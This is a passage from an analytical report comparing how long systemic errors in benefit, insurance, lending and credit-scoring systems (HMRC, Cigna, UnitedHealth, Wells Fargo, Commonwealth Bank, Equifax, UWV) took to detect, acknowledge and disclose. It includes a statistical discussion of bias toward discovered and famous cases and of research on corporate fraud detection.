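Adding the people cleared by payroll checks to those confirmed eligible gives 46% in the pilot and 59% in the rollout. The auditors warn that the figures are hard to compare. The payroll check in the rollout was simpler and more favourable to claimants, and HMRC had begun to accept explanations by telephone without documents. HMRC thinks the telephone calls account for the difference. The 13-percentage-point gap therefore does not prove that the travel data had become less accurate.

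Of the people who lost their payments, 39% were eligible in the pilot, where the payroll check came before the suspension, and at least 59% in the rollout, where it came afterwards. The auditors' press summary gives the number of eligible people suspended as "over 8000", which seems to leave out the 5,327 whom the later payroll check cleared.

The payroll check alone would not have prevented the harm. In the rollout, 8,829 eligible people had to show they were eligible in some other way. Some had done so before HMRC restored the check. Restoring it earlier might have spared them, but the check would still have missed thousands. In the pilot, it identified only 527 of the 1,938 people who turned out to be eligible or still in work.

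When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it added ferry and tunnel journeys to the data, excluded Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to the Republic, and gave everyone a month to reply before suspending payments. By late July it had closed about 650 of the new cases and found almost half of the claimants ineligible. So the match is still wrong about roughly half the families it selects, but most of them now keep receiving payments while they reply. HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people by April. It could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average for their payments to resume, so nobody can calculate the harm in person-days.

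### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023 the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica and the news service The Capitol Forum published an investigation into how the health insurer Cigna refused certain claims. Cigna's PXDX software checked whether the company accepted the tests and procedures on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If it did not, the claim went to a Cigna doctor, who could sign many refusals at once. Internal documents showed that doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees told the reporters that the doctors did not look at patients' records.

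Patients could not tell from a refusal letter that Cigna had handled their claims in bulk. The letter that one patient, the physician Nick van Terheyden, received about a $350 blood test was signed by a Cigna doctor and gave no sign of it. The reporters needed the internal documents to connect his letter with hundreds of thousands of others.

The documents showed how quickly Cigna's doctors signed the refusals, but not how many refusals were medically wrong. Some of the tests may have been unnecessary, and a doctor who read the file might also have refused the claim. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PXDX as a simple way of matching codes to speed up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures, and pointed out that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. Patients whose claims are refused may still have to pay the bill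 themselves.

In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California. They argue that their insurance plans and state law entitled them to a doctor's judgement on whether their treatment was necessary. If they are right, PXDX contained a specification error that affected every refusal made without such a judgement, including those a careful doctor would have upheld. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and allowed the rest to continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the patients' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Cigna had acted unlawfully.

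### UnitedHealth and the naviHealth algorithm

In 2023, the health news site STAT investigated nH Predict, an algorithm that compared a patient with earlier ones to estimate how many days the patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The algorithm belonged to naviHealth, a company that managed older patients' care after they left hospital and was owned by UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. STAT described patients whose insurers stopped paying around the predicted date, although the people treating them thought the patients were not ready to go home.

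In November 2023 STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted, down from an earlier target of 3%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, which leaves staff almost no room to disagree with the prediction. Employees who missed the target risked discipline. If managers enforced the target as the former employees described, the algorithm's predictions largely determined how long patients stayed, even though a person issued each refusal.

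UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It said that the tool helps staff and families plan a patient's care, and that decisions to stop paying follow the terms of the patient's plan and the rules of Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people.

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota the same month. They allege that the algorithm has an error rate of 90%, based on how often appeals reversed a refusal, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 refusals and win 180, and nobody would review the other 99,800. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% cannot be applied to all refusals, much as Michigan's 93% could not. The high reversal rate is still a reason to examine the refusals that nobody appealed.

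In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the families' claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them. The judge let the families pursue claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and its duty of good faith, partly because its plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions.

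## Errors found by staff and internal reviews

The former employees who described Cigna's and UnitedHealth's methods spoke to reporters. Staff can also report errors internally, where somebody has the power to fix them. Lending is a good test of how well this works, because borrowers learn the result of a credit decision but rarely see the calculation behind it. Internal reviews at two banks and an investigation at a credit bureau identified faults that customers could hardly have found themselves. The public learned of these faults between four months and almost three years after the companies corrected the software.

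This interval is the disclosure delay. It is separate from the acknowledgement lag because leaders can acknowledge an error without disclosing it. Companies seldom publish the date their leaders understood an error, so the delays below start on the date of the correction.

### Wells Fargo's mortgage modifications

The American bank Wells Fargo used software to help decide which homeowners behind on their mortgages qualified for a loan modification, which changes the terms to make the debt easier to repay. The software overestimated the lawyers' fees for foreclosure, the legal process by which a lender takes the home, so some homeowners who should have qualified appeared not to.

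According to Wells Fargo's November 2018 filing, quoted in Gibbs Law Group's *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate*, an internal review found the error. It affected accounts in foreclosure from 13 April 2010 until the bank corrected it in October 2015. The filing dates the correction to 2 October, but American Banker's *Wells Fargo sets aside $8M to cover loan-mod mistakes*, which draws on an earlier filing, dates it to 20 October.

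Wells Fargo first disclosed the error to investors on 3 August 2018. According to AP (2018), it had denied or never offered mortgage modifications to about 625 customers who qualified, and about 400 of them had lost their homes. The bank set aside $8 million for compensation, or about $12,800 per customer.

More than eight years passed between the first wrong calculation and the disclosure. The published dates don't show whether the people who corrected the tool in 2015 knew what it had done to customers. If they did, the bank took five and a half years to find the error and another 34 months to disclose it. But they may have changed the fee calculation as routine maintenance, and a later review may have worked out the consequences. In that case, the bank took longer to find the error and less time to disclose it.

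The correction was also incomplete. A wider review found related errors in the maximum fees the tool allowed, affecting accounts in foreclosure between 15 March 2010 and 30 April 2018, when the bank introduced new controls. In November 2018 the bank raised its count to 870 wrongly refused customers and about 545 foreclosures, according to Fortune (2018). Some of these customers might have lost their homes even with a modification, since not everyone who gets one keeps up the new payments. UPI (2018) reported that the bank was then still reviewing its modification tools and had not increased the $8 million. A spokesman said the bank had contacted "a substantial majority" of those affected, according to PYMNTS.

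The error was hard to see from outside the bank. It produced about nine wrong refusals a month, all to people already in serious arrears, who had reason to expect a refusal. A borrower who suspected a mistake would have needed to know the figure the bank had entered for its lawyers' fees to confirm it.

### Commonwealth Bank's overdrafts

An error at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia gave people credit they should not have had. The bank used an automated calculator to check whether some applicants for a personal overdraft could afford one. According to *CBA pays $180,000 in penalties and will write off $2.5 million*, a release from the Australian financial regulator ASIC, a programming error made the calculator ignore some applicants' declared expenses between July 2011 and September 2015. It instead used zero for housing costs and a benchmark for living costs.

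Suppose an applicant earns A$4,000 a month, pays A$1,900 in rent and spends A$1,800 on everything else. The true surplus is A$300. If the benchmark for living costs is A$1,300, the faulty calculator shows a surplus of A$2,700, which makes an overdraft look easy to repay.

William-Smith (2016) reported in *CBA pays $180k breach penalties* that the bank approved 9,577 overdrafts it should have declined and set the limit too high on another 1,152. Few of these customers would have complained about getting what they asked for, and those who later struggled to repay would probably have blamed their own spending. The bank would lose money if they defaulted, but the affected customers made up less than 2% of its overdraft customers, and an unaffordable overdraft looks much like any other bad debt.

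Accounts differ on who found the error. Commonwealth Bank (2016) said that it had identified the error and reported it to the regulator at the time. ASIC's release adds that the report followed an ASIC surveillance, and iTnews' *Programming error forces CBA to write off millions in overdrafts* says the surveillance prompted the bank's review. The bank's statement alone would suggest that it found the error unaided. It is fairest to credit the bank's reviewers with diagnosing the error and the regulator with making them look.

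The penalties and the write-off became public in September 2016, about a year after the error stopped. By then the bank had nearly finished compensating customers, so many of them must have heard about the error sooner.

A second case at the same bank shows that customers who lose money may not notice either. ASIC alleged in a later lawsuit that, from December 2011 to March 2018, the bank charged some business customers far more overdraft interest than it had told them, because of a systems error. That is two years longer than the affordability error lasted. The customers' statements showed the lower rate, usually 16%, so anyone who checked the rate there would have found nothing wrong.

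### Equifax's three weeks of wrong scores

Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, keeps records of people's debts and sells lenders scores based on them. On 17 March 2022 it made an execution error when it changed the code on a server that calculates scores. Some scoring models then measured time from a fixed date instead of the current one. The *Consent Order* (2025) from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, says that Equifax had put "test code" into its live system.

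A wrong date can change a credit score because many of the facts behind the score depend on how much time has passed. Suppose a missed payment counts less against a borrower after 24 months, and someone missed one in February 2020. On 20 March 2022 that payment is 25 months old, but a program that counts only to a fixed date in December 2021 calculates its age as 22 months and produces a lower score.

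Equifax began investigating on 22 March, fixed part of the problem on 6 April and the rest on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with the state. Equifax must have understood at least part of the cause by the first fix, so the detection lag was no more than 20 days. It is unknown who first noticed the odd scores, but it could have been Equifax's own staff or a lender. The New York attorney general later required Equifax to check its business customers' incident reports every week, according to Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*. This suggests that customers' reports can provide useful warnings, whether or not one led to this discovery.

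This error was easier to catch than the banks' errors because it began on a single day, changed many scores at once, and affected scores sent to companies that use them constantly and can compare one week with the next. Equifax concluded that it had scored more than 600,000 people at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores fell by 25 points or more.

Equifax began telling lenders about the error in May, according to NASCUS's *Equifax May Face Class-Action Suit After Credit-Score Glitch*. That was at least three weeks after the full fix. The public learned of the error on 2 August, 116 days after the fix, when The Wall Street Journal reported it and Equifax confirmed it. This delay was more than five times as long as the error had lasted. A borrower sued the next day and attached the newspaper's article to the complaint.

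Correcting the harm depended largely on the lenders, because they knew whom they had refused or charged too much. A person whose lender did nothing might never find out about the error. Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that corrected the terms of a loan or policy. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that "dozens" of them made such corrections in the New York case, although the error had lowered the scores of more than 76,000 New Yorkers.

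The regulators acted long after the error had ended. Pennsylvania obtained $485,000 in 2024 and New York $725,000. In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay a $15 million penalty, which also covered years of mishandled disputes about credit records. Equifax admitted no wrongdoing in any of these settlements. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that Equifax agreed in August 2026 to pay $100 million to settle a class action on behalf of about four million people. A judge preliminarily approved the deal on 17 August, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026).

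The CFPB's order describes another coding error that Equifax made in the same month. This one duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the cleanup it found 10,000 more, some dating back to at least January 2020. Apparently nobody had noticed the older duplicates until the new error led staff to search.

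| | Wells Fargo | Commonwealth Bank | Equifax scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to notice | Unknown | Possibly ASIC | Unknown, by 22 March 2022 |
| First to diagnose | Probably an internal review | An internal review | Equifax's investigators, by 6 April 2022 |
| Software corrected | October 2015, with related errors until April 2018 | September 2015 | 8 April 2022 |
| Public disclosure | August 2018 | September 2016 | August 2022 |

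### The warnings at UWV

The best record of what happens to internal warnings concerns UWV, the Dutch agency that pays disability benefit to employees after two years of illness. In June 2024 the press revealed that UWV had probably miscalculated many of these benefits since 2020. The Dutch court of audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) investigated at the minister's request and published its findings in *Fouten bij WIA-uitkeringen* (2025).

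Doctors and other staff assessed each claim, so most of this was not automated adjudication. They used more than ten unconnected, partly outdated computer systems, retyped figures from one into another, and did some calculations in homemade spreadsheets. The errors had many causes, so they do not count as one systemic error. But the case shows why managers can receive warnings for years and do little about them.

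UWV estimated that it had used the wrong earnings figure in about 32,770 of the 252,081 benefits it awarded from 2020 to 2024. At least 16,385 people received too little, by an average of €2,745 before tax over the whole period. They did not protest, because the rules were too complicated for them to check the result. The number of formal objections did not rise, and neither the ombudsman nor UWV's client council warned of a problem. Front-line staff complained about the computer systems but did not report that they were making more mistakes. The auditors concluded that the staff had not noticed the increase.

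The agency's financial controllers and the staff who checked samples of finished cases did notice the errors. The share of sampled assessments found to be wrong rose from 5% in 2019 to 31% in 2020 and 34% in 2022. These figures are not strictly comparable, because UWV had cut the sample from 2,376 cases to 240 and changed how it chose them, but a sixfold rise was reason enough to investigate. The controllers called the results worrying in a meeting with the board in September 2021, and raised them again in March and April 2022, October 2023 and April 2024.

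In April 2022 the board said preventing errors was a high priority. It agreed to return to the subject but left it off its agenda for 18 months. Managers described the mistakes as small or administrative, or said things had been that way for years. Nobody could easily contradict them, because the reduced samples did not show which offices made which mistakes or how much money claimants had lost.

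The board and the ministry also took reassurance from UWV's yearly report that almost 100% of the money it spent on disability benefit was lawful. The calculation counted only the amount of each error, and in principle only errors made that year. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that UWV pays 100 people €1,000 each, and ten of them are new claimants. It gets three of the ten wrong, by €50 each. The unlawful spending is €150 out of €100,000, so the official figure is 99.85%, although 30% of the new decisions are wrong.

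The ministry received its first specific warning in August 2023, in an evaluation of a new way of organizing the assessments. UWV told officials that the results mainly concerned how well staff had documented their decisions, and the ministry accepted this. In June 2024, after the press had reported the story, the chair of UWV's board gave the minister the same explanation. UWV admitted that summer that benefits were also wrong. UWV (2024) then reported publicly that it might have miscalculated tens of thousands of them.

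The checkers and controllers therefore noticed the rise, but it was mainly the press that forced the acknowledgement. The journalists still depended on the checkers' work, as the newspaper AD based its reporting on internal documents, according to Skipr.

One part of the affair does look like a systemic error. In late 2023 UWV told the ministry that a problem it had found in that year's periodic adjustment of benefits went back to the benefit's introduction in 2006, according to the minister's answers to parliamentary questions, published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2024). The detection lag was therefore about 17 years. Parliament learned in December 2023 about that year's errors and UWV's investigation of earlier ones. AD reported the full 18-year history the following September, when at least 53,000 files were waiting to be checked.

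### What decides whether a warning rises

Warnings are more useful when they go to someone who can act on them and is not responsible for what they criticize. UWV's assessment division made the decisions and also owned the system for checking their quality. For two years the division's director was also the board member responsible for it, which the auditors called a design flaw. The controllers could tell the board about the errors, but they could not order the division to find the causes. In the Dutch childcare affair, Palmen's memo also went to the managers whose decisions it condemned.

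Somebody also has to connect a warning with others like it. UWV considered a wider correction only if its yearly legality check found the same kind of error at least twice or traced it to a system. Otherwise it repaired the one case. In a small sample, an error that affected hundreds of people could turn up only once. Equifax also lacked a process for considering whether a single dispute pointed to a wider problem at the company that had supplied the information. It handled about 765,000 disputes a month and sent most of them to those suppliers. If someone disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days without new evidence, Equifax presumed that the later disputes were frivolous, though a repeated complaint may mean that the first correction failed. The CFPB ordered Equifax to track which suppliers attract repeated disputes or give illogical answers. New Zealand's ministry made a similar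 mistake when it treated its employee's question about winter payments as a query about single cases.

Whether an organization accepts a warning probably depends most on what it would have to give up. Equifax could correct its scores by changing some code, and lenders would not go on paying for scores they couldn't trust. At UWV, more checking meant fewer assessments. The agency was short of doctors and had long waiting lists, which the minister was pressing it to shorten. In 2020 it had moved the staff who did most of the checking to assessing claims, and after the pandemic it did not restore the larger samples. Australian officials who heeded the early legal advice on Robodebt would have had to give up the scheme's expected savings or ask Parliament to change the law. Equifax, too, knew it had no proper way to identify people caught in repeated disputes, and it did not spend the money to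 create one.

There is less evidence on fear of reprisal. In a Tweede Kamer debate, a member cited a preliminary report that UWV's front-line staff did not feel free to raise concerns. The auditors' interviews suggest instead that staff had not seen the decline and tended to solve problems themselves. Both could be true in different offices. Legal protection might help an employee who knows about an error and is afraid to report it. It would not have helped staff who had noticed nothing, and UWV's controllers did not need it, since they repeatedly warned the board, which did not act. Pennsylvania's settlement requires Equifax to train developers in their duty to report violations of the law, but such reports are of little use unless someone else is required to respond to them.

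### The case for handling errors internally first

An organization has good reasons to deal with an error itself before announcing it. Its staff can stop the harm without first persuading an outsider that something is wrong. Early figures are often mistaken, as Wells Fargo's first count was, and a hasty announcement may frighten people who lost nothing or reassure people who did. Employees may also be more open about mistakes if these are fixed before they are publicized. UWV treated its quality checks as a private tool for learning, partly for this reason.

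These reasons justify some delay, but how much depends on what the organization does with the time. UWV kept its detailed results from the ministry for years and learned little from them. Wells Fargo stayed silent for a long time and still had to revise its count three months after publishing it. Some decisions cannot wait for a final count. A homeowner facing foreclosure, or a lender about to refuse a loan, can still act differently if told that a calculation may be wrong. Equifax could have warned lenders while it was still looking for the cause, and they could have waited for corrected scores before refusing loans.

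## Comparing the cases and allowing for errors never found

Twelve of the errors described so far have enough dates to compare. Those that wronged thousands of people a month were found sooner than those that wronged only a few. People inside the organization usually worked out the cause before outsiders made its leaders admit it. The twelve cases cannot show how long a typical error lasts, because they exclude errors that nobody has found.

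### Twelve errors side by side

The table lists the errors in the order they began. A question mark means an entry is uncertain, and "by" gives the latest possible date. The last column gives, in order, who noticed the error, who diagnosed it and who forced its acknowledgement.

| Error | Onset | First signal | Diagnosis | Acknowledgement | Stop | People affected and direction | Noticed; diagnosed; forced |
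|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British State Pension | 1985? | By Jan 2020 | Jan–May 2020 | Aug 2020 | Unknown | 165,000, underpaid | Pensioners; Webb and Jefferies?; Webb and Jefferies |
| UWV benefit adjustment | 2006 | Unknown | 2023 | Late 2023? | Unknown | At least 53,000 files to check, direction unknown | Unknown; UWV; unknown |
| Wells Fargo loan modifications | Mar–Apr 2010 | Unknown | Oct 2015–Aug 2018? | By Aug 2018 | Oct 2015, fully by Apr 2018 | 870, wrongly refused | Unknown; internal review?; unknown |
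| Commonwealth Bank overdrafts | Jul 2011 | Unknown | By Sep 2015? | 2015? | Sep 2015 | 10,729 overdrafts, too generous | ASIC?; bank's reviewers; ASIC? |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Oct 2013 | By Apr 2014 | Apr 2014–Apr 2015 | Aug 2015–2016? | Aug 2015 | Up to 49,910, accused | Claimants and lawyers?; a judge?; lawsuit and press? |
| Dutch CAF 11 stoppages | 2014 | 2014? | Mar 2017? | Jun–Nov 2019 | By Nov 2016 | 287 parents, lost benefit | Parents and lawyer; Palmen; press and MPs |
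| Robodebt | Apr 2015 | Dec 2014 | Dec 2014 | Nov 2019 | Nov 2019 | Almost 400,000, overcharged | Department's lawyers; the same lawyers; test case |
| Equifax scores | 17 Mar 2022 | By 22 Mar 2022 | By 6 Apr 2022 | By May 2022? | 8 Apr 2022 | Over 600,000, scored too low | Unknown; Equifax's investigators; unknown |
| Australian benefit cancellations | 8 Apr 2022 | Unknown | By 2025 | By 2025 | Jul 2024 | 964, lost benefit | Unknown; unknown; unknown |
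| HMRC child benefit | Aug 2025 | Aug 2025? | Mid-Oct 2025 | Oct–Nov 2025 | End Oct 2025 | About 14,400, payments suspended | Claimants; HMRC; MPs and press |
| Winter Energy Payment | 28 Apr 2026 | 30 Apr 2026 | 30 Apr–13 Aug 2026 | 13 Aug 2026 | Aug 2026? | 16,270, payments suspended | An employee; unknown; internal check, perhaps after MPs' queries |
| New Zealand review backlog | 2026 | Unknown | By 27 Aug 2026 | 28 Aug 2026 | Mid-Aug 2026? | Up to 14,450, payments suspended | Unknown; unknown; RNZ and Green MPs |

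Staff made the decisions in the State Pension and CAF 11 cases, so they serve only as comparisons. Cigna and UnitedHealth are absent because no court has ruled that their practices were wrong.

The counts of people do not all measure the same thing. The Michigan figure, from Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017), covers everyone the agency accused, including people whose fraud finding stood. The same source reports that the agency reversed 85% of all 62,784 findings, but that rate applies only to the cases software decided alone. The overall rate is about 70%.

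Some dates depend on what a researcher counts as the fault. In April 2014 a Michigan judge blamed a glitch, while the plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed a year later blamed the lack of human oversight, or "robo-adjudication", as Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* reported. It is also unclear who deserves credit for the agency's 2016 review of its findings. A Guardian report reproduced by the AI Incident Database says the review followed concerns from federal officials, including Congressman Sander Levin.

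HMRC's first signal is similarly hard to identify. The National Audit Office records one call from a claimant in the week beginning 28 July 2025 and 14 the week after, but HMRC may have been right to suspend some of the callers' payments.

Someone inside the organization probably diagnosed the error in seven of the nine cases with evidence about who did. An outsider probably forced the organization to acknowledge the error in seven of the eight cases with evidence on that point. Most accounts of an inside diagnosis come from the organization itself, which has a reason to say it found its own mistake. The exceptions are Robodebt and CAF 11, where official inquiries established that the organizations' own legal specialists had explained the faults years before the leaders accepted them.

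### What goes with a short lag

A detection lag might be shorter if the error wrongs many people at once, if it immediately costs them a payment, if the victims can compare their cases, or if somebody outside the organization holds a record that contradicts the result. The next table compares nine of the errors on these four circumstances. It leaves out Robodebt, which had no detection lag, and the UWV and backlog errors, for which there is too little evidence.

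| Error | Detection lag | Wrong decisions a month | Immediate loss of payment | Victims in contact | Outside record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax scores | At most 20 days | Over 600,000 in three weeks | No | No | Lenders' earlier scores |
| HMRC child benefit | About 2.5 months | 4,800 | Yes | Through MPs and press | Tickets, school letters |
| Winter Energy Payment | 2–107 days | 4,600 | Yes | Little sign of it | No |
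| Michigan's MiDAS | 7–19 months | 2,000 | For some | Through lawyers | Employers' wage records |
| Australian cancellations | About 27 months? | 36 | Yes | No | No |
| Dutch CAF 11 stoppages | 2–3 years | One group, all at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| Commonwealth Bank overdrafts | About 4 years | 215 | No | No | No |
| Wells Fargo loan modifications | 5.5–8 years | 9 | No | No | No |
| British State Pension | About 35 years | 390 | No | Not until 2020 | No |

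The number of wrong decisions per month fits the lags best. The four errors that produced about 2,000 or more a month all had lags of 19 months or less, while the other five probably had lags of more than two years. An error that affected everyone at once could still have a long lag. The CAF 11 families all lost their benefit at the same time, but they were so few that officials treated the affair as an isolated case.

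Errors that stopped payments immediately were not always diagnosed quickly. The four such errors had lags ranging from a few months at most to about three years. Of the four errors that stopped no payments, three lasted at least four years. The exception was Equifax, whose customers were lenders that used its scores constantly. A sudden loss of payment may therefore prevent the longest lags.

Outside records were available in three of the four fastest cases. They help only if someone checks them, as travellers did when HMRC told them they had emigrated. The effect of victims comparing their experiences is harder to judge, because victims come into contact partly as a result of the error being discovered. Michigan's claimants and Britain's pensioners found one another largely through lawyers and journalists who already suspected a common cause.

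The pattern for the number of wrong decisions is weaker evidence than it looks. If the number made no difference, there would be a 1 in 126 chance of the four errors with the most wrong decisions a month also being the four found fastest. But a threshold of 2,000 a month is easy to pick after seeing the lags, and testing four circumstances gives four chances of finding a match. Most of the monthly rates are also totals divided by duration, which tends to give a long error a low rate. A dozen cases chosen because they are well documented can suggest what to look for, but they cannot prove that any of these circumstances shortens the lag or show by how much.

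### Errors nobody has found yet

The five errors that began in 2022 or later each took no more than about three years to diagnose, while the four that began before 2012 each took at least four years. The table leaves out errors that haven't been found yet, such as one that began in 2022 and will take ten years to find, so this difference doesn't show that organizations have become better at finding their mistakes.

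A worked example shows how strong this bias can be. Suppose errors start at an even rate over ten years, and an undiscovered error has the same chance of being found each month, however long it has lasted. The lags then follow an exponential distribution. Suppose also that the true mean lag is six years, and that a researcher lists every error found by the end of the ten years.

The chance that someone has found an error that began *u* years before the end is 1 − e^(−*u*/6). The average over all values of *u* from 0 to 10 is

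1 − (6/10) × (1 − e^(−10/6)) ≈ 0.51.

The researcher therefore has about half of the errors. The lags of these found errors total about 1.29 years for every error that started. Dividing by the share found gives their mean lag, 1.29/0.51 ≈ 2.5 years, which is less than half the true mean. On average, the missing errors have already lasted 3.7 years and will last another six.

Plotting the lags on the list by starting date would also make detection appear to get much faster, even though it had not changed. The list includes 79% of the errors that began in the first year, with a mean lag of 3.5 years, but only 8% of those that began in the last year, with a mean lag of about four months.

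A longer list of cases from the same ten years would not solve the problem. Doubling the true mean lag from six years to 12 would raise the mean lag among the errors on the list only from 2.5 years to 2.9. It would also reduce the share of errors found from a half to a third, but a researcher cannot work out that share from a list of discoveries.

Medical researchers can handle a similar problem because they know which of their patients are still alive and how long each has survived. If the researcher also knew about the undiscovered errors, dividing the total time that all the errors had run by the number found would give the correct answer of six years. This can't be done for real systemic errors because nobody has a list of the undiscovered ones.

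Unlike the errors in the example, real errors are not all equally easy to find. If some are obvious and others almost invisible, the list will consist mainly of the obvious ones, and the true mean could be further from the observed mean than it is in the example.

### Long errors and fame

Publicity has the opposite effect. Errors that last longer usually harm more people, and errors with more victims are more likely to make the news. Suppose ten errors last one year each and ten last nine years each, for a mean of five years. If one of the short errors and nine of the long ones become famous, the mean lag among the famous errors is 8.2 years.

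The two biases partly offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. In the ten-year example, if an error's chance of becoming famous is proportional to its lag, the famous errors have a mean lag of 4.2 years, closer to the true mean of six than the earlier figure of 2.5. Over a much longer period, fame would have a larger effect, and the observed mean could exceed the true one.

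The best-documented cases also tend to be ones in which leaders resisted for years, because that is when governments tend to order a royal commission or a parliamentary inquiry. The table therefore probably overstates how long leaders usually take to accept an error. It also leaves out errors that organizations fixed quickly and quietly.

### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, examined a larger group of 40 algorithms that critics wanted organizations to abandon. They found candidates in earlier research and three public databases of AI incidents, asked experts for others, and searched for cases outside the United States and Europe. They chose cases that had enough public information for a timeline and came from a range of fields, and stopped adding more when new cases produced no new themes. Organizations had abandoned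 24 of the 40 by the time of the study.

The study divides the campaigns into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or be missing.

- Discovery is when the public learns that an algorithm exists or that it does harm.
- Diagnosis is when critics gather evidence about its results and the decisions behind it.
- Dissemination is when they spread their concerns, often through the press.
- Dialogue is when the algorithm's owner responds to them, sometimes in court.
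- Decision is when the owner or a public authority chooses to repair, keep or abandon the algorithm.
- Death is when the owner phases the algorithm out and people seek redress for past harm.

"Diagnosis" has a wider meaning here than in the comparison of the twelve errors. Critics can gather plenty of evidence of harm without knowing its cause, so the date the harm was documented can't be substituted for the date the cause was found.

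Owners dropped most of the abandoned algorithms by choice. When a court or regulator forced the decision, it took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to obtain a settlement. In Oregon, by contrast, officials decided to drop a tool for screening child welfare calls two weeks after a news agency reported on it, although the pilot had been running for four years.

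An owner who gives way after a news story never faces a judgment, so the courts receive the cases in which the owner refuses. This could explain why court cases take longer, even if going to court does not itself slow things down. Robodebt fits this explanation because its test case followed years of resistance.

Johnson and colleagues also found that organizations dropped consumer products, such as chatbots, sooner than systems that judge people who may not know an algorithm is involved. Chatbot users see the answers and can post them online, while Wells Fargo's borrowers had nothing comparable to show one another. Algorithms that other procedures depended on were also harder to drop, since an agency might have to train people to do the work instead.

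Like the table of twelve, the study can't show how often harm goes unnoticed, because every algorithm in it had critics. Many of those critics objected to a system's purpose, such as police surveillance, rather than to a mistake in it. One Dutch example also seems to combine two affairs. It describes a court stopping an algorithm that had wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud. The court ruled on SyRI, a system that linked government records to look for fraud, but the mass accusations were part of the childcare benefits affair.

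### Who reveals corporate fraud

Research on corporate fraud offers larger samples and an estimate of how much fraud goes undetected. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits and removed those that courts had dismissed or companies had settled for small sums. They then read about 800 news articles on each case to identify who had first brought the fraud to light. For the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower.

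The researchers excluded frauds that a company's own management or board had brought to light, which left 152. Employees revealed 17% of these, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, 7%. No group revealed more than a fifth. Law firms revealed only 3%, which seems low given lawyers' role in Michigan and Australia. But the researchers credited whoever started the exposure, and in Australia the lawyers mainly forced the government to accept a fault that others had already explained.

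When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the media's share of discoveries rose from 13% to 24%. This supports the suspicion that a list of famous errors exaggerates how much journalists discover. The share credited to employees may be too low, because a reporter's story sometimes begins with an employee's private tip.

Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees reported fraud. American law gives people who report fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of the money the government recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees who came forward by name, 82% said that their employer had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job. A caseworker who notices that an agency is underpaying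 pensioners would get nothing from this kind of reward, because correcting that error costs the government money.

### How much fraud stays hidden

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, estimates how many frauds escape detection. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and about a fifth of large listed American companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and investors and reporters looked for the next scandal among them. The study counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

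Among companies with other auditors, the share caught committing fraud is the share that commit it multiplied by the usual chance of detection. If Andersen's former clients were equally likely to commit fraud, and the scrutiny exposed every case, the share caught among them is simply the share that commit it. Dividing the first share caught by the second therefore gives the usual chance of detection. With invented figures, if investigators catch 1% of the other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, that chance is one in three.

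The real estimate was also about a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Results for different measures of misconduct ranged from 29% to 52%. Dyck and colleagues checked the first assumption by comparing the companies before the collapse, and found no sign that Andersen's clients had been more dishonest. The second assumption is less plausible, since some frauds must have gone undetected despite this scrutiny. That would make the true detection rate lower, so they treat a third as an upper limit.

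A similar study of systemic errors would need an event that forced some agencies, but not others like them, to recheck their old decisions. Equifax's cleanup of duplicated debts was a small event of this kind, and it uncovered 10,000 older duplicates. But nobody can calculate a detection rate from one company with nothing to compare it with.

The figure of one third may not apply to unintended errors. People who commit fraud try to hide it, whereas an agency unaware of its mistake leaves the evidence in its files, which should make errors easier to find. But at least one person knows about a fraud and may confess or be overheard, while nobody may know about an error. Investors who profit when share prices fall and lawyers who sue after sharp drops also watch large companies, but no similar group looks out for a pensioner who is underpaid by a few pounds. Because these differences have opposing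 effects, it is unclear whether errors are more or less likely than frauds to stay hidden.

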